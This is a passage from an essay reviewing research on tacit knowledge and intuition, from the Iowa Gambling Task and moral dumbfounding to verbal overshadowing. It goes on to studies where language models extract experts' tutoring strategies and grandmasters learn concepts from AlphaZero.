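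"Unconscious" may be the wrong word for what Reber's subjects had. They knew that one string looked right to them and another looked wrong, but they couldn't explain where the impression came from.

### What the sweat means

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had attacked a claim that was not central. On the somatic marker hypothesis, emotional signals help people choose, whether or not they are also conscious of the facts. They added that if sweating merely followed from knowing which decks are bad, it would be hard to explain why patients who knew this did not sweat.

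They also argued that the sweating began before players knew enough about the decks. Maia and McClelland (2005) reexamined their own data and found that by card 50 at least 80% of their players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. The 1997 experiment had found no statistically significant difference in sweating between the decks before that point. But Maia and McClelland hadn't measured sweating in their own players, so they were comparing two different groups of people.

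Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured skin conductance and knowledge in the same 32 volunteers. Most had enough knowledge to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Until then, they did not sweat more before choosing from a bad deck. Only the players who later showed knowledge sweated more after losing on one. Reacting strongly to a loss may help people learn, or attentive people may both react more and learn more.

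The wider literature modestly supports the somatic marker hypothesis. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 healthy players. Those who sweated more in anticipation played slightly better (a correlation of .22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in players' performance). Players also sweated slightly more before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. That effect was only .10, and journals' preference for positive results has probably inflated it. The two experiments in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* add little support. In one, losses raised skin conductance, but the effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for how far the game had gone. In the other, wins raised it.

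It is also unclear what a player could learn from a sweaty palm. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which they preferred. The sweating seems to depend on how much is at stake on the next card. Bechara and colleagues replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative, but then the player needs another signal to tell which kind it is, and nobody has found one in the skin.

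The patients' poor play still needs explaining. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked good at first, and patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty may therefore be giving up a choice that used to pay. In simpler tasks, too, some patients could report that the rewarded picture had changed but did not change their responses. Bechara and colleagues argued that breaking a rewarded habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is an emotion. Maia and McClelland replied that the damaged area connects directly to the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions, so the signal would not have to travel through the body.

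The patients show that a person can know which deck is bad and still choose from it, so their problem isn't a lack of information. But the game provides only weak evidence that bodily reactions guide healthy people to the right deck before they know which one it is.

### The siblings in the cabin

The appetite view of moral judgement does not depend on which card players sweat, or when. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that a moral verdict usually arrives as a sudden sense of approval or disapproval. Reasoning comes afterwards, and is more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge looking for the truth. Haidt thought that people can reason their way to a new verdict alone, but rarely do. More often, he argued, another person's argument changes their minds by triggering a new intuition.

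His best-known evidence comes from interviews he carried out with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy around 2000. They told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, who decide to have sex once in a cabin by the beach. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer than before. Only about a fifth of the students said this was all right. In another story, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory takes home a piece of a donated body, due for cremation, to cook and eat. Even fewer students accepted that.

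The interviewer then argued against each reason the student gave. If a student mentioned the risk of a deformed child, the interviewer brought up the contraception again, and if a student feared emotional damage, the interviewer replied that there was none. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain why the act was wrong but just knew that it was. Haidt called this state moral dumbfounding. The same students had much more to say in defence of their judgements when they discussed whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife.

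Haidt and Thalia Wheatley also hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust at an ordinary word such as "often". These people judged behaviour more harshly if the description contained the word. A few even condemned a student who had only chosen discussion topics that would interest everybody. If that result were typical, it would strongly support the appetite view, because disgust at a word is no evidence about a student. But in 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of disgust unrelated to the behaviour being judged, and found that it made moral judgements harsher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. After they corrected for unpublished studies that found no effect, little or no effect remained.

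In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman asked people whether they believed the story about the siblings. Many doubted the narrator's claim that the night left the relationship unharmed. Others held that incest is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone. When the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed either reason, they found almost nobody who condemned the siblings without a reason.

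The interviews in effect violated the Information Criterion. The interviewer asked about harm that had happened, while the students may have been responding to harm that could have happened. Matthew Stanley, Siyuan Yin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested this in 2019. People judged such an act more wrong the more likely they thought it was to cause harm, even though it caused none in the story. Drawing their attention to what could have gone wrong made them judge it more harshly.

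Even so, ticking a reason on a list does not show that the person's verdict was based on it. Ericsson and Simon had warned that agreeing with an interviewer's suggestion is weaker evidence than mentioning something unprompted. Cillian McHugh and colleagues applied a similar standard in 2020. They ruled out dumbfounding only if people had both brought up the reason themselves and endorsed it, and in later studies they also checked whether people applied it consistently to other cases. Few people met the full standard when the reason was harm, and a fair number again admitted that they had no reason. Maia and McClelland's questionnaire may have the same problem, since asking players about the size of deck B's losses could prompt them to start thinking about those losses.

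Royzman and colleagues showed that Haidt had counted too many people as having no reasons for their judgement, but McHugh and colleagues showed that some people still count as having none. Neither result settles whether the feeling that moved those people was blind.

### Feelings that learn

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton accepted that intuitions are largely matters of feeling, but rejected the assumption that feelings are crude reactions which only reasoning can correct. Drawing on research into how animals and people learn from rewards, he argued that feelings belong to a learning system that forms expectations about value and risk, compares them with what happens, and revises them.

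The simplest rule of this kind fits on one line:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The term in brackets is the surprise. Suppose a player starts out expecting zero from every deck and her learning rate is 0.1, so that each card moves her expectation for that deck a tenth of the way towards the result. After nine cards from deck B at $100 each, she expects about $61 from the next. The tenth card pays $100 but costs $1,250, a result of −$1,150, and her expectation drops to about −$60. On deck D, nine cards at $50 each raise her expectation to about $31, and a tenth that pays $50 but costs $250 lowers it to about $8. She now correctly prefers D to B. She could also learn that B is the riskier deck by keeping a second running average of how large the surprises have been.

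She doesn't need to be aware of any of these numbers to notice that deck B has begun to feel wrong. The feeling is affective, in that it attracts or repels her, and it also carries information about the deck.

Railton's account suggests another way to understand "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Imagine that two siblings play a single round of Russian roulette in their cabin. The gun doesn't go off, they find it thrilling, and they feel closer afterwards. Most people would condemn this too, even when reminded that nobody was hurt. Nobody would call them irrational, because they are alarmed by how risky the act was. People who have spent years watching families and love affairs go wrong may feel a similar alarm about Julie and Mark, even if they can't list the experiences that taught them to feel it.

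Whether this counts as hidden reasoning depends on how strictly reasoning is defined. The rule has no premises or conclusions. It keeps a running total but no record of individual cards, so the player could not recover her evidence from the feeling, just as Klein's commanders could not recover each house fire they had seen.

### Telling a judgement from an appetite

Unlike a mere appetite, a feeling of the kind Railton describes changes when the evidence changes, and it is about how things are, so it could turn out to be mistaken. A man who learns that the only food in the house is poisoned will not eat it, but he is still hungry, and his hunger isn't a mistake. By contrast, unease about deck B grows with the losses, and it would be mistaken if the deck were a good one.

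Some bodily reactions respond quickly to evidence. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment by William Grings and colleagues in which people learned that one signal came before an electric shock and another did not. The experimenters then told them that the signals would swap roles. On the next trial, before they had any experience of the swap, people's skin responded to the signal that had been safe and not to the one that had come before the shocks.

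Other feelings barely change in response to evidence. Haidt's interviewers dipped a sterilised cockroach into apple juice and offered the juice to students. Most refused to drink it, though they had no reason to think it would harm them. Similarly, someone who falls ill with flu after eating oysters may be unable to face oysters for years, even though she knows they didn't cause her illness. Her aversion did come from experience, so experience can shape appetites too. But the aversion responds to only one kind of evidence, what happened after the meal, and a doctor's explanation doesn't change it. The difference between appetite and judgement is therefore one of degree, and depends on how many kinds of evidence can change the feeling.

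A learning system also corrects itself only if it keeps receiving evidence. A player who hits the $1,250 loss early and never draws from deck B again will not find out if someone swaps it for a better one. Her dread will stay as strong because nothing will give her reason to doubt it. Most people are in this position with acts they find disgusting. They avoid the acts and avoid hearing about them, and people who have done them keep quiet. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, moral disgust at rare and secret acts is among the intuitions least likely to have had good feedback.

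Disapproval of incest is partly a response to something relevant, since Stanley and colleagues found that it rises when people think about what could go wrong. But Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported in 2003 that the longer people had lived with an opposite-sex sibling as children, the more strongly they condemned sex between other people's siblings. How long a student lived with her brother as a child is no evidence about Julie and Mark, so to that extent her verdict on them is a personal aversion.

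## Faces and jams: when putting a judgement into words makes it worse

Haidt's interviewers asked students to explain their moral verdicts, and other researchers asked neonatal nurses to explain their hunches. People may answer such questions wrongly, as Nisbett and Wilson warned. Trying to answer may also make their later judgements worse. Polanyi believed that skilled movement suffers in a similar way, as when a pianist concentrates on her fingers. Since 1990 psychologists have looked for a similar effect in memory and taste.

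### Describing a bank robber

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Half of them then wrote a description of the robber, while the others listed American states and their capitals. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of a set of photographs, those who had described him succeeded about 25 percentage points less often. The result was surprising because going over something in words usually helps people remember it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called the effect verbal overshadowing.

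Later experiments found a smaller drop, about 12 points on average, and some found none. Most had few participants. In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the study in 31 laboratories, using Schooler's original video and photographs.

The replications changed the order of the tasks by mistake, which turned out to be useful. In the main 1990 experiment, people did an unrelated task for 20 minutes, then described the robber and went straight on to the photographs. In the replications, people described him straight after the video, then spent 20 minutes on a crossword before seeing the photographs. One of the laboratories noticed the error. Before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers arranged another round with the tasks in the original order, and 22 laboratories completed it.

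| When people described the robber | Drop in correct identifications, 1990 | Drop in the replications |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, with a wait before the photographs | 22 points | 4 points (margin of error 1 to 7) |
| After a wait, just before the photographs | 25 points | 16 points (margin of error 12 to 20) |

All 22 laboratories found a drop when the description came just before the photographs. The 22-point figure comes from a different 1990 experiment, which was so small that the true drop could have been anywhere from 1 to 44 points.

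Moving the description changes both how long people wait before describing the robber and how long they then wait before seeing the photographs. Alogna and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. The police would want to know, because witnesses seldom see a lineup minutes after giving a description. If the harm wears off before the lineup, most cases are safe. But witnesses also seldom describe a criminal immediately after seeing him, so if the harm comes from describing a face late, most cases are at risk.

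Some of the drop may also be due to caution rather than worse memory. Among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to pick the wrong man. The robber was always among the photographs, so being more reluctant to choose anyone could only lower their scores. In a real lineup without the culprit, the same reluctance would protect an innocent suspect.

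### Reasons for liking jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether explaining what they like also makes people's judgements worse. They had 49 college students taste strawberry jams and compared the students' preferences with experts' ratings. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the researchers chose five jams that covered a range of quality. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. The correlation with the experts' ratings was .55 for students who had not analysed the jams and .11 for those who had.

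With five jams, fairly small changes in a ranking can make that much difference. A student who swaps the experts' first and third choices, and their fourth and fifth, has a rank correlation of .50 with them. One who swaps only their first and fourth has a correlation of .10.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, and then judge by those. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who likes a Monet painting at first sight. When she asks herself why, it occurs to her that a haystack is a boring subject and that some of the colours are not very pleasing, so she decides she likes the painting less. In lens-model terms, she has changed the weights she gives to the cues.

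Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since people aren't wrong to like a jam that experts rate poorly. Wilson and colleagues therefore checked whether people stayed happy with their own choices. They asked 43 women to rate five posters, a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, then let each woman take one home. Twenty of the 21 women who had not given reasons took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had first written down why they liked or disliked each poster. When telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others. Wilson and colleagues think that the easily stated reasons had faded by then and the women's usual taste had returned.

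The MIT Press Reader raises two doubts about the jam study. The students' comments on each jam closely matched their rating of it, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their preferences, so they were working from memory. In an early version of the study, five students explained their view of each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to settle the question, but the harm may come partly from describing a taste after the memory of it has faded.

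Nobody appears to have repeated the jam study on the scale of the robber study, so its figures deserve less trust. Wilson and Schooler found the same pattern when 243 students chose between courses, but the "expert opinion" there came from other students' course evaluations, which are a poor guide to how much people learn.

### Wine drinkers without the words

If describing something makes people rely on their words, it should do most harm to those who can perceive much more than they can say. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested this on 107 adults: 39 who rarely or never drank red wine, 43 who drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training, and 25 who were wine professionals or had taken several wine courses.

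Each person tasted a red wine from an opaque cup, then spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. They then tasted four wines and rated how sure they were that each was the one they had tasted before. Among those who did the crossword, the untrained drinkers recognised the wine about as well as the experts. Untrained drinkers who had described the wine did clearly worse. Describing it made no difference to the experts. Novices who described it did slightly better, though that could be chance.

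The untrained drinkers could taste wine nearly as well as the experts but were much worse at talking about it. On a short quiz, they averaged 1.9 out of 4 and the experts 3.8. Melcher and Schooler report a similar result with faces, where describing a face made people worse at recognising it only if it was of their own race. People are better at seeing how the features of a familiar kind of face fit together, and that is harder to describe than a single feature such as a nose.

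Describing something seems to put people into a way of judging that relies on words, which they can leave again, rather than erase their memory of it. Melcher and Schooler cite an experiment in which people overcame the harm when the researchers restored the surroundings in which they had first seen the thing. In another, people who described one face also became worse at recognising faces they had not described, which would be odd if the words had only replaced their memory of that one face. In the wine study, the harm appeared with the first wine but not when people repeated the procedure with another. That fits this explanation, but it also means the main result comes from one judgement by each of 43 people.

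Trained experts who share a vocabulary can therefore probably explain their judgements without spoiling them. Wine experts' descriptions are also of some use to other people. In one experiment, experts matched white wines to other experts' descriptions better than novices did. Analysing reasons also seems to change people's opinions less when they know the subject. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people who knew little about politics changed their views after analysing their reasons, while well-informed people did not.

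It is less clear that the vocabulary itself protects the experts. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016) compared 24 wine experts with 24 novices. The experts were better at remembering wines and naming smells, but those who were good at naming smells did not remember them better. Melcher and Schooler suggest that experts may also have practised switching between the words and the taste. Either way, explaining a judgement mid-shift may harm it more for a nurse whose best description is "look of the baby" than for a chick sexer who can say "round", though nobody seems to have tested this.

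### Leaving the choice to the unconscious

Wilson and Schooler concluded only that it is sometimes better not to examine a choice. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) went much further, arguing that people can consciously consider only a few things at a time, while unconscious thought can combine a large amount of information. They therefore advised people to think carefully about which oven mitts to buy, but to leave the choice of a car to the unconscious.

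In their best-known experiment, participants read about four imaginary cars with 12 features each. The best car had nine good features and the worst had three. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes. Others spent the four minutes solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards. According to the MIT Press Reader, 60% of the distracted participants chose the best car, compared with only 25% of those who had thought about the cars, the rate expected from guessing. Each group had only about 20 people.

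Dijksterhuis and colleagues also questioned real shoppers. At IKEA, those who had thought most about what they bought were less satisfied a few weeks later. But the thinking may not have caused their dissatisfaction, because people may think longest about a sofa when none on offer quite suits them.

In *On making the right choice* (2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 students, under the conditions that supporters of the theory had identified as most favourable to it. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after a three-minute word puzzle. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers then combined 61 results, including their own. Distraction had a statistically significant advantage in 12 of them, all from fairly small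 studies, and thinking had a significant advantage in four. The average advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, and it shrank to 0.02 when they corrected for unpublished studies. The related claim that distraction helps people detect lies also failed when other researchers tested it again.

Careful thought may still help with complex choices, even though the participants who thought carefully in these experiments did no better than those who worked on a word puzzle. They could not look at the list of features again and had to think about dozens of facts from memory, whereas someone buying a real car can go back to the brochure. Many participants may also have made up their minds while reading, since those who could think for as long as they liked took an average of only 23 seconds.

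The "best" car was also the one with the most good features, so cupholders could count as much as fuel economy. In later studies, researchers asked participants how much each feature mattered to them. Most people chose the car their own answers favoured, whether they had thought about it, been distracted or chosen immediately.

### Footballers who attend to their feet

What Polanyi said about skilled movement is better supported. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues had experienced footballers and novices dribble a ball around a row of cones. On some runs the players listened to a series of words and repeated a particular word whenever they heard it. On others they kept track of which side of their foot was touching the ball and reported it when they heard a tone.

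The experienced players were slower with their right foot when they attended to it than when they listened for the word. Novices were faster when they attended to the foot, and so were the experienced players when they used their weaker left foot. Attention therefore harmed only the practised skill, which fits Anderson's account of compilation. A practised player who attends to each touch has to take the merged steps one at a time again, while a beginner is still doing that anyway.

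These players had to watch and report on their movements while making them. They could instead study a film afterwards, as the pianist did, or leave most of the describing to someone else, as the chick sexer Heimer Carlson did. That putting a judgement into words can make it worse is a reason to choose carefully when to ask people to explain it, particularly if they perceive well, have few words for what they perceive and are about to use the judgement again. It doesn't show that nobody can put the judgement into words. Many of the wine experts must once have been untrained drinkers who could taste more than they could say, and who later learned the words.

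## Mathematics tutors: a language model writes down what experts could not

In the 1980s, companies and universities tried to put experts' knowledge into computer programs called expert systems, which store if-then rules and apply them to a user's answers to questions. Somebody first had to get the rules from an expert, so experts' difficulty explaining their skills became an engineering problem. The economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014.

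*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes an early system that covered 17 diseases and 41 features that a grower could check in the field. Plant pathologists told the team how they made each diagnosis. For powdery mildew, they gave three main signs (the disease appears in August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew grows on their upper surface) and two supporting signs (dry weather and a temperature at or above normal). The main signs carried 80% of the weight and the supporting signs 20%. A plant with all three main signs and one supporting sign would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, above the 0.65 that the system required before it offered a diagnosis.

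So experts could state a good deal, but according to *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, the work of extracting such rules is the main reason expert systems never became common, though many worked. Businesses chose databases, which are much easier to build and maintain. However, D'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, suggested that extraction could be fairly simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

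### Learning from examples

One way to avoid the problem is to collect an expert's decisions and let a program find the rules. The soybean team also did this, using a few hundred of the pathologists' diagnoses to produce a second set of rules. Some of these rules looked odd. A plant can meet the rule for purple seed stain in two ways, and the second requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of purple. This presumably worked because few other diseases in the examples fitted that description, but a pathologist probably wouldn't explain the diagnosis that way.

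In 1980 Michalski and Chilausky found to their surprise that rules of this kind diagnosed soybean diseases more accurately than the experts' stated rules. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, objected that the program had started with some knowledge taken from experts, and ran a cleaner comparison. They asked business students to grade about a hundred imaginary lecturers on a five-step scale, using four facts about each, such as how well the lecturer raised students' interest. The students then wrote down the rules they had followed, about 13 each. The researchers also fitted a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, to 70% of each student's grades, and tested both the network and the rules on the other 30%.

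For all 14 students, the network predicted the grades better than the rules the student gave for his or her own grading. The average squared error was 0.32 for the networks and 1.27 for the rules. A weighted sum, like the formulas that Goldberg fitted to clinicians, had an error of 0.53. Based on the spread of the grades, always guessing the average grade would have given an error of about 0.98, so it would have predicted the grades better than the typical student's rules did.

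These were first drafts, though, whereas people who built expert systems revised their rules over months. The students also weren't experts, and 25 of the 39 who graded the lecturers did not complete a set of rules they were satisfied with.

A trained neural network may predict an expert's decisions well, but a novice can't learn much by looking at its weights. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, may help because a researcher can show one an expert's decisions and ask for the rules behind them in plain English.

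### Eight steps for answering a child's mistake

Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They used conversations between tutors and children in the first to fifth grades, collected by Rose Wang and colleagues. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and an expert teacher later wrote an alternative reply. In one, the tutor asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and the child answered ten. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the try, then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

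Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and drawn up a framework of three decisions. The tutor decides what kind of error the child has made, which strategy to use, and what the strategy is meant to achieve. Each decision has seven to eleven options, but the framework doesn't match strategies to errors.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to compare the novices' replies with the experts' and extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps:

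1. Identify the mistake.
2. Begin the reply by acknowledging the child's effort.
3. Explain the concept.
4. Ask questions that lead the child to think about the mistake.
5. Give an example that shows the correct method.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the child has understood.
8. End with encouragement.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one set of steps without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations after being told to use exactly three steps, the same number as in the interview framework.

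The researchers then tested the guidance on new mistakes. In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 of them. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The first study's scores also took into account how human the reply sounded. The table gives the results, with margins of error for the novices.

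| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 (0.126 to 1.561) |
| Framework from interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 (−0.277 to 1.134) |
| Steps written without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 (−0.242 to 1.207) |
| Three steps written from conversations | 0.623 | 0.463 (−0.253 to 1.180) |
| Eight steps written from conversations | 0.716 | −0.088 (−0.784 to 0.607) |

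Replies based on the eight steps scored higher than those based on the interview framework, by 0.246 points when GPT-4o wrote them and by 0.517 when novices did. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can tell, as Polanyi held, and that a language model can recover some of what they cannot tell from what they do.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of −0.088 does not establish that novices with the eight steps did as well as experts. The true gap could be as large as 0.6 points in the experts' favour or nearly 0.8 in the novices'. The effect of the guidance was also small compared with the differences between replies. In a simple analysis, the kind of guidance accounted for about 1% of the variation in the gap.

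### Did the steps come from the experts?

Most of the novices' gain was in caring, where those with the eight steps scored 0.818 points higher than those with the interview framework. The overall gap is the average of the gaps in caring and usefulness, so the advantage in usefulness was only about 0.2, which could easily be chance. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the advantage in usefulness was 0.170, also within the range of chance.

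The second step, to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, probably explains much of this. It is easy to follow, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had read it opened with something like "Great job", compared with about 40% from novices whose steps were not drawn from conversations. The interview framework includes encouragement only as an item on its menus. But praise is a doubtful example of knowledge that experts have and cannot express. The novice in the cookie conversation had no guidance and still praised the child, and the expert added the drawing.

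GPT-4o's steps also did about as well as the interview framework when the model was given nothing from an expert, presumably because its training text included plenty of advice about teaching. This suggests that the interview framework was a weak baseline, and a better write-up of the same interviews might have helped the novices more. For example, Militello's interviews with neonatal nurses led to rules about what to do when particular signs appear together, which a list of options lacks.

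In one check of whether the model had learned from the experts or only copied their style, Cho and colleagues replaced the eight steps with other people's advice. Tips on teaching writing led to clearly worse replies, even after the researchers swapped the writing terms for mathematical ones. General tips on correcting students, published by two American colleges, did about as well overall as the eight steps. They scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower for usefulness but made up for this mainly with higher scores for caring. So the eight steps seem to contain something useful about teaching mathematics that general advice leaves out. In another version, where the model could search all 420 training conversations, its steps also beat the general tips overall.

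The researchers also varied the number of conversations. With one to three, the resulting replies scored near or below the experts' own. With many more, they scored consistently higher, then levelled off. Cho and colleagues read this learning curve as evidence that the model was picking up how experts decide. But learning a style can also take more than three examples, which weakens that evidence. Another result also fits poorly with their interpretation: steps written from no conversations led to replies that scored about 0.39 points above the experts'. A handful of conversations therefore seems to have made the steps worse before more of them made the steps better.

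The benefit of seeing experts' conversations is harder to find with newer models. Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. Steps written from the conversations again beat the interview framework, but they did not clearly beat steps written without them. The interview framework could also have been in these models' training data, whereas GPT-4o's training data ended about two weeks before Wang and colleagues released the framework. Steps from Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, produced worse replies than the interview framework did.

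### What the scores measure

GPT-4o with no guidance scored within 0.05 points of the experts, and with the eight steps it scored 0.675 points above them. A model of an expert's judgement can outperform the expert by being more consistent, as Goldberg's formulas did, and the guided replies varied less than the experts'. But the scores may also reflect criteria the experts were not trying to meet. The researchers had added to the definition of usefulness that a good reply guides the child to correct the mistake instead of giving the answer. The experts did not have that definition in front of them when they wrote their replies, and the framework from the interviews includes the strategy "affirm the correct answer".

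To check the scoring, eight students who had tutored mathematics for about three years on average rated 40 of the replies. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of .79) and less well for usefulness (.54). The results also held up when another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, did the scoring, so GPT-4o was not just favouring its own work. But nobody measured whether any child learned more, and a reply can make a better impression without teaching more, as with the fluent and the stumbling lecturer.

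Cho and colleagues scored the quality of the replies, not how closely they matched the experts', so the study did not test whether the steps predict what experts do. Biederman and Shiffrar, by contrast, showed that people who followed their rule made much the same mistakes as professional chick sexers. A direct test of the tutoring steps would take new examples of children's mistakes, use the steps to predict whether an expert would draw a picture, ask a question or simplify the problem, and count the correct predictions. The eight steps would probably do badly, because they recommend nearly the same sequence for every child. They are sound advice that helped novices earn higher scores, but they do not explain how an expert chooses a drawing for one child and a question for another.

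Cho and colleagues add that they studied only one subject, in which experts' behaviour is unusually easy to observe, and only the immediate effect on novices. Some other recent work on extracting tacit knowledge with language models tests knowledge that somebody could have written down all along. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) had a model question the employees of simulated companies, played by other models, about a table of data. It recovered the full description 94.9% of the time, but the researchers had given the simulated employees the facts in words. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational.

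### From a chess program to grandmasters

Unstated skill can also pass the other way, from a machine to a person. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Nobody wrote its strategy, and it can't explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack.

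AlphaZero turns each position into a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights, one for each number and most of them zero. They started from positions where the program had considered two lines of play and chosen one. At each move, the weights had to give the chosen line a total at least as high as the rejected one:

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

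Here *z* is the list of numbers for a position, *v* is the set of weights, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the list had only three numbers, (5, 2, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2, 4) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give totals of 5 and 1, so they qualify because the chosen line has the higher total. AlphaZero seems to choose lines where the first number is higher, and the researchers can establish this without knowing what that number stands for.

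Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that could be taught, so they tested each candidate on an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and kept the concept only if it then did better on others of the same kind, and improved more than it did after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

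Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They first solved some unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. Three of the grandmasters improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 correct out of 12. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, they found AlphaZero's move 25% of the time before studying its solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

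Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since there were only four players and some puzzles may have been harder than others. They also suggest that the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Comparing them with a group that studied AlphaZero's play in random positions could have tested this. The researchers made that comparison with the weaker version of the program, but not with the grandmasters.

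If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them much as chick sexers learn rare types, by making a judgement and then seeing the right answer. The weights are explicit in that anyone can print them, but no player could use them during a game. We may lack words for such concepts because strong programs organise chess differently from people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network of grandmaster strength. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers.

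Schut and colleagues tried to describe one of the concepts. In one puzzle that illustrates it, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where a grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The pawn's advance exposes the enemy king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In another, the program repositions its queen to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The researchers summarise the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, often by placing the pieces better, a description that would also fit many ordinary good moves.

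## Can a judgement be rational if the judge cannot give reasons?

A neonatal nurse who says only that a baby doesn't look right may be relying on cues that an interviewer could, with patience, help her describe. But she has to decide whether to call a doctor before then. Philosophers disagree about whether she is being rational, partly because they use the word in two senses. They may call her belief rational because she inferred it from other information that she takes to support it, or because it is justified, meaning that it is reasonable for her to hold.

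Whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether it was inferred. A gambler who reasons that red is due because black has come up six times in a row has made an inference, but his belief is unjustified. Someone who sees a cow in a field in good light is justified in believing that a cow is there, but may not have inferred it from anything.

### The tortoise's question

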